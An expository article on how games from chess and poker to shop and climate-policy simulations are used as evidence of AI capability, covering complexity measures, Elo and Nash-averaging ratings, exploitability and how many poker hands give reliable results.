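# Games of Increasing Complexity as Evidence of AI Capability

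## What a series of games is meant to show

In a game-based evaluation, an AI system plays a game and researchers use the result to judge what the system can do. "Game" here covers chess, poker and video games, and also computer simulations of a shop or of climate policy, so long as players choose among permitted actions and a rule turns the outcome into a score. Researchers often arrange these tests in a series that grows more complex and lifelike, and treat each success as evidence for some larger claim about AI.

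The appeal of games is largely practical. A game's rules define the goal and the allowed moves, which nobody has written down exactly for a task like preparing a meal. The rules also determine who won, which makes progress hard to dispute, as Plaat points out in *Learning to Play* (2026). Repeated play then produces a rating. The Elo system calculates ratings from results between pairs of players, with a chess beginner starting at about 800 points and a professional at about 2400. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) adds that games are fast, cheap and easy to control. OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day during training, according to VentureBeat. Real-world tasks such as running a company can't be repeated that often. Games also come with human opponents of known strength. DeepMind's AlphaGo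 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in 2016, and spectators needed no technical knowledge to understand the result.

AlphaGo and OpenAI Five are special-purpose systems, each built and trained for one game. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is trained on a broad range of material for many uses and then asked to play. Special-purpose systems often improve through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to wins. Ataraxos, a program for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, played 163 million games this way before it beat a four-time world champion 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A language model needs a harness to play at all. This is the software that connects it to the game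 and controls what information it receives, what it remembers and which tools it may use.

### Chess as a first problem

The mathematician Claude Shannon made the classic case for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would act as a wedge for attacking others. He listed eight possible kinds of machine, including ones for routing telephone calls, translating languages and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He thought such work involved more than numbers. It required something like judgement and a good deal of trial and error, and its answers varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, as in arithmetic.

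Shannon gave four reasons for choosing chess. The rules define the moves and the goal precisely. The game's discrete structure suits a digital computer. The problem is neither trivial nor too hard. People generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking".

Shannon based his judgement about the difficulty of chess on a count of possible games. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Perfect play was therefore infeasible, while merely legal play was easy, and Shannon aimed for a level between the two. His program would look a few moves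 ahead, assume that the opponent always picks the most damaging reply, and score the resulting positions with a rough formula that gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as mobility and weak pawns.

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified the expensive computer time he was spending on chess by calling chess the drosophila, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Ensmenger traces the phrase's history in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained the comparison in a talk to computer-chess researchers. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that elephants are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that fruit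 flies produce a new generation within two weeks, and that thousands of them can be kept cheaply in a bottle. This defence holds only if the work teaches something about inheritance in general, because nobody wants better fruit flies.

McCarthy came to think that computer chess had not met the condition. After IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had devoted themselves to breeding fruit flies for racing. Programmers had dropped techniques that human players use and that harder problems require, such as discarding unpromising moves early, because raw computing power won more tournaments. The historian Ensmenger similarly concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights and drew researchers away from more fruitful work. Neither doubts that Deep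 Blue played superb chess, but they question what else its win shows, which depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### Four claims a win may support

The most modest claim is that the system tested has a specific skill. Lanctot (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, lists sequential decisions, reasoning under uncertainty and long-horizon planning among the things games require of language-model agents, and rates each of ten games along several such dimensions. Journalists make the same link more loosely. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* covers Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other, and pairs chess with logical thinking, poker with risk, and Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, with social skill. Good poker results show directly that a system plays poker well, but concluding that it handles risk well requires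 an inference.

A win can also be evidence that a training method would work in other fields, even if the network it produced can only play chess. Kasparov took this view of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned several board games through self-play. He wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that its approach might be duplicated in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". That condition is restrictive, since self-play needs a simulator that can reliably determine who won, and few human affairs have one. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish reusing a method from reusing a trained system. Their example is DreamerV3, a learning program that handled more than 150 tasks with a single training configuration but learned a separate model for each. This is good evidence for the method but no evidence that any one of the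 resulting models is versatile.

A series of games can also be meant to show that a system is versatile, meaning that it can learn unfamiliar tasks. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose to test this with games that people have designed for other people, giving the machine the same playing time as a human newcomer. They regard games as miniatures of real activities, which cultures use to prepare their members for life. They therefore argue that a system that could learn any such game as readily as a person would have the main abilities that human life requires. On this view, an excellent result after millions of practice games is little evidence of versatility, because the test is meant to measure how quickly a system learns.

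The boldest claim is that future AI will outperform people in real strategic affairs such as business, diplomacy or war. Laboratories usually suggest this without saying it outright. In a 2018 interview with VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, described systems like AlphaZero as a stepping stone to general AI. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced Game Arena, likened planning and adapting under pressure in a game to the thinking that hard problems in science and business require.

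### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a win to a useful skill runs as follows.

1. The game demands the ability: a player who lacks it cannot do well.
2. The score reflects the ability, rather than luck, weak opponents, earlier exposure to the game or help from the harness.
3. The ability works the same way outside the game.

If all three premises hold, we can expect the system to show the ability where it matters. But the argument needs all three, and if each is 80% likely and they are independent, the odds that all three hold are only about even (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

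Premise 1 fails when a machine finds another way to win. Noam Brown, a researcher who works on game-playing AI, gave VentureBeat the example of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. Simple bots have beaten human players at it for decades, largely through fast reflexes and accurate aim, even though the game looks very hard for a computer because it involves cooperation, long-term planning and a partial view of the field. McCarthy made the general point in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that chess needs some intellectual mechanisms and not others, and that programs can replace some of those that people use with large amounts of computation.

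Premise 2 can fail even when the rules leave no doubt about the result. Luo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of 100 short video games when they ran in real time, and that the same model passed 75.0% when each game paused to let it think. They conclude that a score describes the whole configured system, including the harness, rather than the model alone. Premises 1 and 2 together make up what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

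Premise 3 is appealing largely because of experience with people. Someone who plays excellent chess can usually also read a contract, plan a journey and learn a new card game. Observers unconsciously expect the same of machines, and Plaat suggests that this may be partly why victories such as Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's attract so much publicity. The expectation has no basis for a special-purpose system but some basis for a general-purpose model, since the same model does write contracts and plan journeys. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses the same abilities for those tasks as for games.

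The other claims need modified versions of the premises. A claim about a training method requires the method to carry over, so the natural test is to use it to train a new system in a new field. A claim about learning needs a stricter version of premise 2, because a game described in the model's training data does not test whether the model can learn an unfamiliar one. A forecast needs the further premise that progress will continue from the games machines have mastered to real-world tasks they have not. A defeat today does not refute such a forecast, nor does a victory come close to establishing it.

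### One series, from chess to climate policy

Suppose a short series of games is meant to test strategic judgement, the capacity to choose well when the outcome depends on other people whose plans are hidden. The series might include chess, poker, a simulated shop and a climate-policy simulation. Each stage supports a different premise, and success at several stages does not automatically amount to evidence of strategic judgement. If one system wins at chess and a different one makes money in the shop, no system has passed both tests. General-purpose models have made the series more interesting because one model can attempt every stage.

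Chess is strongest as evidence for premise 2. The game has no dice or hidden cards, opponents have published ratings, and a long match makes a fluke unlikely. As a test of strategic judgement, it gives weak support to premise 1, because both players see the whole board and Deep Blue could rely on examining about 200 million positions a second.

Poker partly fixes that weakness because players have imperfect information. They cannot see everything relevant, above all each other's cards. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) compares the poker player to someone in a bidding war over a house, who knows their own limit but not their rival's. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains that poker was added to the platform partly because real decisions rarely involve perfect information. Poker strengthens premise 1, because looking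 ahead from a fully visible position is no longer enough, but it does so for only one part of strategic judgement. Most strong poker programs work out how much better each alternative bet would have done and adjust their play accordingly, so winning shows skill with hidden information but is little evidence of skill at reading people. Luck also makes the scores noisier, so researchers need many more poker hands than chess games to tell two players apart.

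In the simulated shop, a model orders stock, sets prices and pays bills, and its final bank balance is the score. This design supports premise 3, since a real shopkeeper does much the same things and cares about much the same number. But it weakens premise 2, because the balance depends partly on how the designers made the simulated customers behave. A model that discovers a quirk in their spending can score well without any commercial sense.

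The climate-policy simulation is the game closest in subject to the strategic affairs in the boldest claim. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which each player is an idealised country or region. Every year from 2016 to 2085, each player sets its effort on energy, methane and land use at zero, half or full, and invests 0, 3 or 8% of its output in preventive measures. A neural network that imitates a climate model calculates the global temperature from the players' combined emissions. The game's subject matter strengthens premise 3, but nobody can rerun seventy years of real diplomacy to check how closely the game matches it.

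Premise 1 is less secure here than the importance of the subject suggests. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) sets a related task, choosing a path for a global carbon price in a detailed model of energy, land, water, climate and the economy. Four systems had 24 attempts each per run. The best results in all three settings came from CMA-ES, a standard numerical optimiser that tries batches of candidate solutions and moves towards the better ones. CMA-ES does not represent countries, treaties or voters. A high score on this task is therefore evidence of skill at searching for a good price path, and a language model that matched CMA-ES would not have shown political judgement by doing so.

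## How games are ordered by complexity and realism

The games in a series that runs from chess to climate policy are supposed to become more complex, meaning harder for the player, and more realistic, meaning more like some activity outside games. There are exact measures of complexity, at least for board games, but they capture only part of what makes a game hard, and there is no comparable measure of realism.

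### Counting positions and games

In *Searching for Solutions*, Allis (1994) defined the two standard measures of a game's size. One of them, state-space complexity, is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Most of these cannot occur, for instance because one side has had too many turns, and removing them leaves 5,478.

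Game-tree complexity measures how many lines of play a game allows. A game tree starts at the opening position and branches at every turn into all the legal moves. Strictly, game-tree complexity is the number of end points in a tree just deep enough to show who wins under perfect play. Nobody can calculate that number for a large game, so researchers estimate it as bᵈ, where b is the average number of legal moves per turn and d is the usual length of a game, counting each player's turn separately.

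For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80. Since log₁₀ 35 ≈ 1.544, 35⁸⁰ is 10 to the power 80 × 1.544, or about 10¹²³, close to Shannon's 10¹²⁰. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, and 250¹⁵⁰ is about 10³⁶⁰. These exponents are rough. If an average Go game lasts 211 moves instead of 150, the same formula gives 10⁵⁰⁶.

Allis's estimates for seven games were as follows.

| Game | Positions | Game tree |
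|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |
| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Checkers | 10¹⁸ | 10³¹ |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Chess | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹²³ |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ |
| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ |

The size of the tree indicates how much computation an exhaustive search would take, but no strong player searches exhaustively. AlphaGo reduced both numbers in the formula, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One neural network proposed promising moves, which lowered b. Another estimated who was winning, which lowered d because the program could stop searching long before the end of the game.

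Measuring the complexity of a game with hidden pieces also requires counting the ways those pieces could be arranged. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on 40 squares. Many pieces are identical, including eight scouts and six bombs, so the number of different arrangements is 40! divided by the number of ways to swap identical pieces, or about 1.4 × 10³³. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the 1,326 two-card hands in Texas hold'em poker. The most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they are unworkable for Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10⁶⁶ arrangements for each player, but that figure matches the count for both armies together,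 since (1.4 × 10³³)² ≈ 2 × 10⁶⁶. The same paper gives the size of Stratego's game tree as 10⁵³⁵.

### What size leaves out

Eight other properties affect what a game demands, and bᵈ captures few of them.

**Hidden information** changes what good play is. A chess player loses nothing by always choosing the best move, even if the opponent can predict it. But a poker player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals a strong hand by betting, so good play requires some random bluffing. Sokota and colleagues point out that the value of a decision then depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards. Fog of War chess adds hidden information to chess by preventing players from seeing all of the opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program called Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player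 16–4 at this game.

**Chance** enters through dice or shuffled cards. It differs from hidden information. In backgammon, for example, players see the whole board but cannot know the next roll. Authors do not always separate the two. Allis classed backgammon as a game of imperfect information, whereas *ProxyWar* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI-written game programs, labels the number puzzle 2048 "Perfect+Random".

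**The number of players** matters because two opponents in a game with one winner have nothing to gain from cooperating, so each can aim for a strategy that holds up against any opponent. With three or more players, alliances become possible and a strategy is no longer guaranteed to hold up. Some games require teamwork from the start, such as the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, in which two players cooperate against a third without seeing each other's cards.

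In games played in natural language, the number of possible moves is almost meaningless as a measure of difficulty. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word messages, nearly all of them nonsense. Werewolf is hard mainly because players must work out whom to believe.

**Real-time play** limits how long players can think. Perolat and colleagues contrast Stratego, which rewards slow deliberation, with video games such as StarCraft and Dota, where players must make most decisions quickly and by instinct. Generals.io, an online game of territory and armies, combines time pressure with hidden information and long-term planning. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

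**Length of play** makes it harder to tell which decision caused a win or a loss, and small errors in a prediction can grow until planning further ahead is useless. Still, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) proposes leaving out of the count every turn on which only one move is optimal, because enough computation would find that move. This suits a player with unlimited computing power, but for any other player, finding the only winning move in a chess position may be the hardest part of the game.

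**Unstated rules** force a player to experiment to find out what each action does. The formula bᵈ assumes that the player already knows.

**Goals the player must choose** arise when a game has no fixed way to win, as in the building game Minecraft. Players also choose some of their goals when a game defines the final score but not how to achieve it. For example, a player running a simulated shop has to decide whether to seek loyal customers or quick sales.

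The table compares eight games and simulations on these properties. The last three rows describe types of game, whose details vary between versions.

| Game | Hidden information | Chance | Players | Natural language | Real time | Length | Unstated rules | Goals to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | No | 2 | No | No | About 80 moves | No | No |
| Texas hold'em | Opponents' cards | Shuffled deck | 2 or more | No | No | A few bets per hand | No | No |
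| Stratego | Identity of pieces | No | 2 | No | No | Often hundreds of moves | No | No |
| Generals.io (one against one) | Much of the map | Random map | 2 | No | Yes | Long | No | No |
| Werewolf | Players' roles | Random roles | Several | Yes | No | Several rounds | No | No |
| Video game without instructions | Varies | Varies | Usually 1 | Little | Often | Minutes to hours | Yes | Sometimes |
| Simulated shop | Customers' demand | Usually | Usually 1 | Often | No | Months of simulated trading | How customers respond | Intermediate goals |
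| Climate-policy simulation | Varies | Varies | Usually several | Rarely | No | Decades, in yearly steps | How the climate responds | Rarely |

### Room for skill

A game can have an enormous game tree and still give a good player no advantage. Suppose two people take turns writing digits until they have a hundred, then toss a coin to decide who wins. The tree has at least 10¹⁰⁰ branches, but practice does not improve a player's chance of winning.

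*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) describes a measure that avoids this problem. The depth of a game is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. On the Elo scale, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. A chess beginner and a professional are 1,600 points apart, which is enough for 23 levels.

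Cauwet and colleagues collected lower bounds for the depth of several games: 40 levels for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker. The figures come from different sources, including mailing list posts, and do not all follow the same method, so the broad order is more reliable than the exact numbers. For example, they list 14 levels for Go on a small 9×9 board, based on a range of about 2,200 Elo points, but the 60% rule would give 32 levels for that range.

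Depth also depends on which players are included. Cauwet and colleagues note that comparing bank account numbers would be a very deep game, because the person with the higher number always wins. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021), a paper on reconstructing lost rules, is closer to the ordinary idea of depth because it bases depth on the number and complexity of the strategies players can learn. A good game in this sense offers simple strategies to beginners and harder ones as they improve.

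Even a suitable group of players may not have a clear ranking. Three players of similar strength can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because their styles clash. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), such circles matter less as players approach the highest level. A mid-level program's win over one opponent is therefore weaker evidence of general strength than a champion's win.

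Chance reduces the number of levels. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) compared the spread of ratings in large sets of online games and found that poker contains about as much skill as chess would if a coin toss decided three games out of four. Under that rule, a chess player who normally wins 90% of the time would win 60% (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50%). Players would need a gap of about 382 Elo points in ordinary chess, instead of 70, to be one level apart. The range from beginner to professional would contain five levels instead of 23.

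Longer matches partly offset the effect of chance. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* reports that skill prevails in poker after about a hundred games. Players can also introduce randomness. Stratego has no dice, but its best players must vary their play unpredictably. Sokota and colleagues say that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess.

### Why there is no single ladder

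The two measures of size rank go-moku and chess differently. Go-moku has far more positions than chess but a much smaller game tree, and it proved far easier for computers. Allis solved two versions in 1992, meaning he established the result of perfect play, while chess remains unsolved. A go-moku player can keep making threats that allow only a few replies, so the program could ignore most of the board. The solution for the simpler version took 11.9 days of processor time and contained about 139,000 positions, a tiny fraction of the game's 10¹⁰⁵ positions.

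Othello is larger than checkers on both measures, yet machines surpassed people at Othello first. Allis wrote in 1994 that several Othello programs were clearly stronger than the best human players. In checkers, the champion Marion Tinsley had defended his title against the program Chinook with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Tinsley recognised patterns whose consequences a program could find only by looking 50 or more turns ahead.

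The order of difficulty also changes when methods change. In 1994 Allis expected Go to remain too hard for computers for at least another decade because programs could not learn from experience. A beginner who had played a few hundred games could beat the best of them. AlphaGo did learn from experience, first from 30 million positions in human games and then from self-play. Go's game tree was as large as before, so its size cannot fully explain the earlier failures.

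The order of difficulty is different again for language models. A game's fame may matter more than its size, because these models are trained on human writing. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compared models on 35 games. On one measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 for ordinary checkers and zero for two versions on smaller boards. The smaller versions have fewer positions, but the model had probably seen much less text about them.

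Realism is separate from complexity. Stratego has a far larger game tree than poker but is no more like real life. A shop simulation with one product and three possible prices could use real sales data and still be a tiny game. In the climate-policy game described earlier, each country chooses among 3⁴ = 81 combinations of settings a year. Over 70 years, a single country has 81⁷⁰, or about 10¹³⁴, possible plans, more than the estimated number of chess games. That number doesn't measure how faithfully the simulation represents climate politics, because adding more settings would increase it without making the countries behave any more like real ones.

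### A test of language models on simple and complex games

If games did form one ladder, models' results on it could show which abilities are improving. Taylor Gordon Lunt tried this in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Lunt distinguished "shallow thinking", which applies familiar rules and short calculations, from "deep thinking", which discovers new strategies in a space too large to search. He suspected that language models had improved mainly at shallow thinking. If so, successive models should differ less on complex games than on simple ones, and people should do better on complex games compared with the models.

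The experiment used three well-known games and three that Lunt invented to resemble them. He rated chess and his Fantastical Chess as complex, 9×9 Go and his Shove as moderate, and Connect Four and his Hugs and Kisses as simple. The six players were four OpenAI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, a program that chose legal moves at random, and a team of five people from Lunt's circle. No person played the same game twice, so that nobody could gain experience across matches. On every turn, the models received the rules, earlier positions and a list of legal moves. Each pair of players met once at each game, making 90 matches.

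Adding up Lunt's results for each pair of games gives these scores out of ten, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Games | Random moves | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderate | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Complex | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

Lunt concluded that the results suggested his first prediction was right and clearly supported his second. The gap between the oldest and newest models was 7 points on simple games and 5.5 on complex ones. People scored half as many points as GPT-5 on simple games and beat it by 1.5 points on complex ones. Models did no worse on the invented games, although Lunt had predicted they would because they could not have memorised strategies for them. GPT-5 scored 14 points out of 15 on the invented games and 13 on the classic ones.

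The moderate games do not fit the first prediction. They produced the widest gap between models, 9 points, but a steady trend would have put their gap between those of the other two pairs. Lunt's Elo-like ratings show the same pattern, with gaps of 1,670 points for simple games, 3,539 for moderate games and 1,211 for complex games. He warned that ratings from different rows were not comparable, so even the difference between the simple and complex games' gaps is hard to interpret.

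The classification is also open to dispute. Lunt cited the number of legal moves, about 35 for chess and fewer than seven for the simple games. But a 9×9 Go board offers 81 opening moves, so by that measure Go is more complex than chess. The trend would then reverse, and the gap between models would be largest on the most complex games. Other measures, such as the number of positions, support Lunt's order.

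The sample was also very small. The comparison between people and GPT-5 on complex games includes only two direct matches, and each model played each opponent once per game. The human players were beginners, so the comparison is limited as evidence about human ability. Lunt called the work a pilot experiment and acknowledged most of these limits. One reader objected that the models had plainly improved at complex games. Lunt replied that he had predicted only a smaller improvement, and that the data mildly supported this.

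Later results suggest that the simple games can test more than shallow thinking. GPT-5 won all five of its Connect Four matches in Lunt's experiment, against beginners, older models and random moves. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), newer models faced a stronger opponent, a search program that tries out many possible continuations before each move. The most capable models in that study played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly and the matchstick game Nim perfectly, but they won no games of Connect Four against the search program.

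## How play is turned into a score

A finished game produces a list of moves and a result. To turn these into a published score, researchers have to decide who plays whom, how many games to run, how to treat illegal moves, and which people, if any, to compare the system with. These decisions can change a ranking even if every move stays the same.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player a rating R and predicts the score that player A will get against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

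E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.316, A's expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the new rating as R + K(S − E), where R is the old rating, S is the actual score and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, A gains about 8 rating points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

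The prediction depends only on the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Kaggle Game Arena sets its lowest-rated chess model to zero, so a rating of 1300 there is not comparable with a human player's 1300. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate the conversion between the two scales by playing the models against several skill levels of the chess program Stockfish, but they warn that the estimate is less reliable outside the range of those levels.

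Game Arena also calculates all its chess ratings together from the full set of results, instead of adjusting them after each game. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. For two equal players who never drew, the 95% margin of error on a 40-game score would be about 15 percentage points either way, or roughly 110 Elo points. Results against the other models narrow that margin.

### When players beat each other in a circle

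Elo assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each player wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, although the true figure is always 0% or 100%.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its position-judging network beat a version that used its move-proposing network in 70% of games. The move-proposing version beat another program, Zen, in every game, but Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

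A player's ranking also depends on who else enters. If a second scissors player joins a rock-paper-scissors tournament, rock wins two of its three matches and ranks first, as *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out. A company that enters several similar models in a contest could unintentionally raise or lower a rival's rating in the same way.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with such copies. In their method, two imaginary managers each secretly pick a player from the pool and want their pick to win. They may pick at random, with any probabilities they like. In a Nash equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing their probabilities alone. If the pool is rock, paper and scissors, each manager picks each player a third of the time. A player's Nash average is its expected result against the equilibrium mix.

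If each winner in the circle wins 99% of the time, its log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are 4.6. When an exact copy of C is added, a simple average over the four entrants gives B a score of (−4.6 + 0 + 4.6 + 4.6)/4 = 1.15 and A a score of −1.15, so B seems to be the best player. The equilibrium instead splits C's third between the two copies, giving each a sixth. B's Nash average is then −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0, and everyone else's is also zero.

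The weight given to each game can change what a set of results appears to show. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published scores for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. When they let an imaginary opponent choose the mix of games that was hardest for the players, the human tied with the best programs. This suggested that earlier reports of better-than-human play had relied on a collection with many games that suited machines. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge players on only a few tasks when much more data is available, and that users cannot give extra weight to tasks they consider important. A small change in the results can also shift the mix abruptly.

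Scoring Werewolf takes a further step because it is a team game with unequal roles. In Game Arena's version, two werewolves play against a seer, a doctor and four villagers. A model's win rate depends on its role and teammates as well as its skill. Game Arena's equilibrium ratings build on a method from *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025). The method uses an imagined game in which one player picks a test question and two others each pick a model to answer it. At equilibrium, a model's rating is the amount that one of the model-pickers would gain or lose by switching to it.

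The Werewolf version replaces questions with roles. It uses about 31,000 games to estimate what each model contributes in each role, then combines these contributions into a net rating. The breakdown can reveal a weakness that an overall win rate would hide, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's poor results as the seer.

Games with three or more players are harder to score because they can have several equilibria that give different ratings. Liu and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or on the right, either of which works if everyone does the same. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) adds that some extensions of Nash averaging to more players lose its protection against copies. Liu and colleagues designed their rule for choosing an equilibrium partly to restore that protection.

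### Exploitability

These ratings all depend on which opponents entered. Exploitability instead measures the most an opponent could win on average if it knew a strategy completely and played the best response to it.

Suppose each round of rock-paper-scissors is worth one point, which the loser gives to the winner. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25 points per round, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and someone who mixes the three equally has an exploitability of zero.

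An exploitable player can still get respectable results. Always playing rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks rock, paper or scissors at random. The same problem affects the poker test in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), where language models play a program that stays close to equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents. A model loses money if it takes a bad action, but not if it takes reasonable actions with the wrong frequency. GPT-5.3, for example, responded to an opening raise by re-raising only when it held one of its very best hands, which revealed those hands. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, but their benchmark does not measure this.

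An exact calculation has to find the best response across every possible deal and sequence of bets. This is feasible for two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports a strategy good enough to call that game "essentially weakly solved". No-limit hold'em is far larger because players choose how much to bet, so researchers usually rely on matches, whose results depend partly on luck.

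### How many hands of poker are enough

Researchers usually report poker results in big blinds won per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Suppose that results for blocks of 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. The average over n blocks has a standard error of 100/√n, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. To bring the margin down to 5, we need

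1.96 × 100/√n = 5, so n = (196/5)² ≈ 1,537 blocks, or about 154,000 hands.

Even with that many hands, a player whose true edge is exactly 5 has only about an even chance of a result high enough to rule out an edge of zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 314,000 hands.

Many published contests are much shorter. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare Game Arena with PokerBattle, an online contest among nine language models, and PokerBench, which is mainly a collection of solved poker situations. The table also includes the GTO Wizard test, and all the margins use the same assumed standard deviation, before any correction for luck.

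| Contest | Hands per model | 95% margin (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| PokerBench | Under 2,000 | More than ±44 |
| PokerBattle | About 3,800 | ±32 |
| GTO Wizard Benchmark | 5,000 | ±28 |
| Game Arena | About 180,000 | ±4.6 |

Short contests can still separate strong language models from weak ones, because language models differ far more in skill than professionals do. Game Arena's best and worst poker models were 141 big blinds per 100 hands apart, a gap that even 2,000 hands would probably reveal. But a contest of that length cannot rank two similar models. Even the 20,000 hands that each pair played in Game Arena leave a margin of error of about 14 big blinds per 100 hands.

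Researchers can also remove some of the luck. Game Arena plays every sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping the players' seats and cards, so that neither model gets better cards overall. The GTO Wizard test uses AIVAT, a method that estimates how much chance events changed a player's prospects and subtracts the effect. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. The example would need about 15,000 hands instead of 154,000, and the margin for 5,000 hands would fall from 28 to about 9.

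Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) seats ten models at a table for games of 100 hands. The same model could win with one seating and go out early with another, so Vals AI played each of ten sets of shuffles with ten different seatings. It then calculated ratings with TrueSkill, a system that can handle games with many players and records the uncertainty of each skill estimate.

TrueSkill uses the order in which players finish, while Game Arena counts the chips they win, so the two can rank the same players differently. Grok 4 came third in Game Arena on chips because of large wins in favourable pairings, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

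### Scores relative to people

Points in one video game cannot be added to points in another. Ying and colleagues deal with this in AI GameStore, their collection of 100 short games, by comparing each score with the median human score for the same game:

Normalised score = clip(100 × model's score / human median, 1, 10,000)

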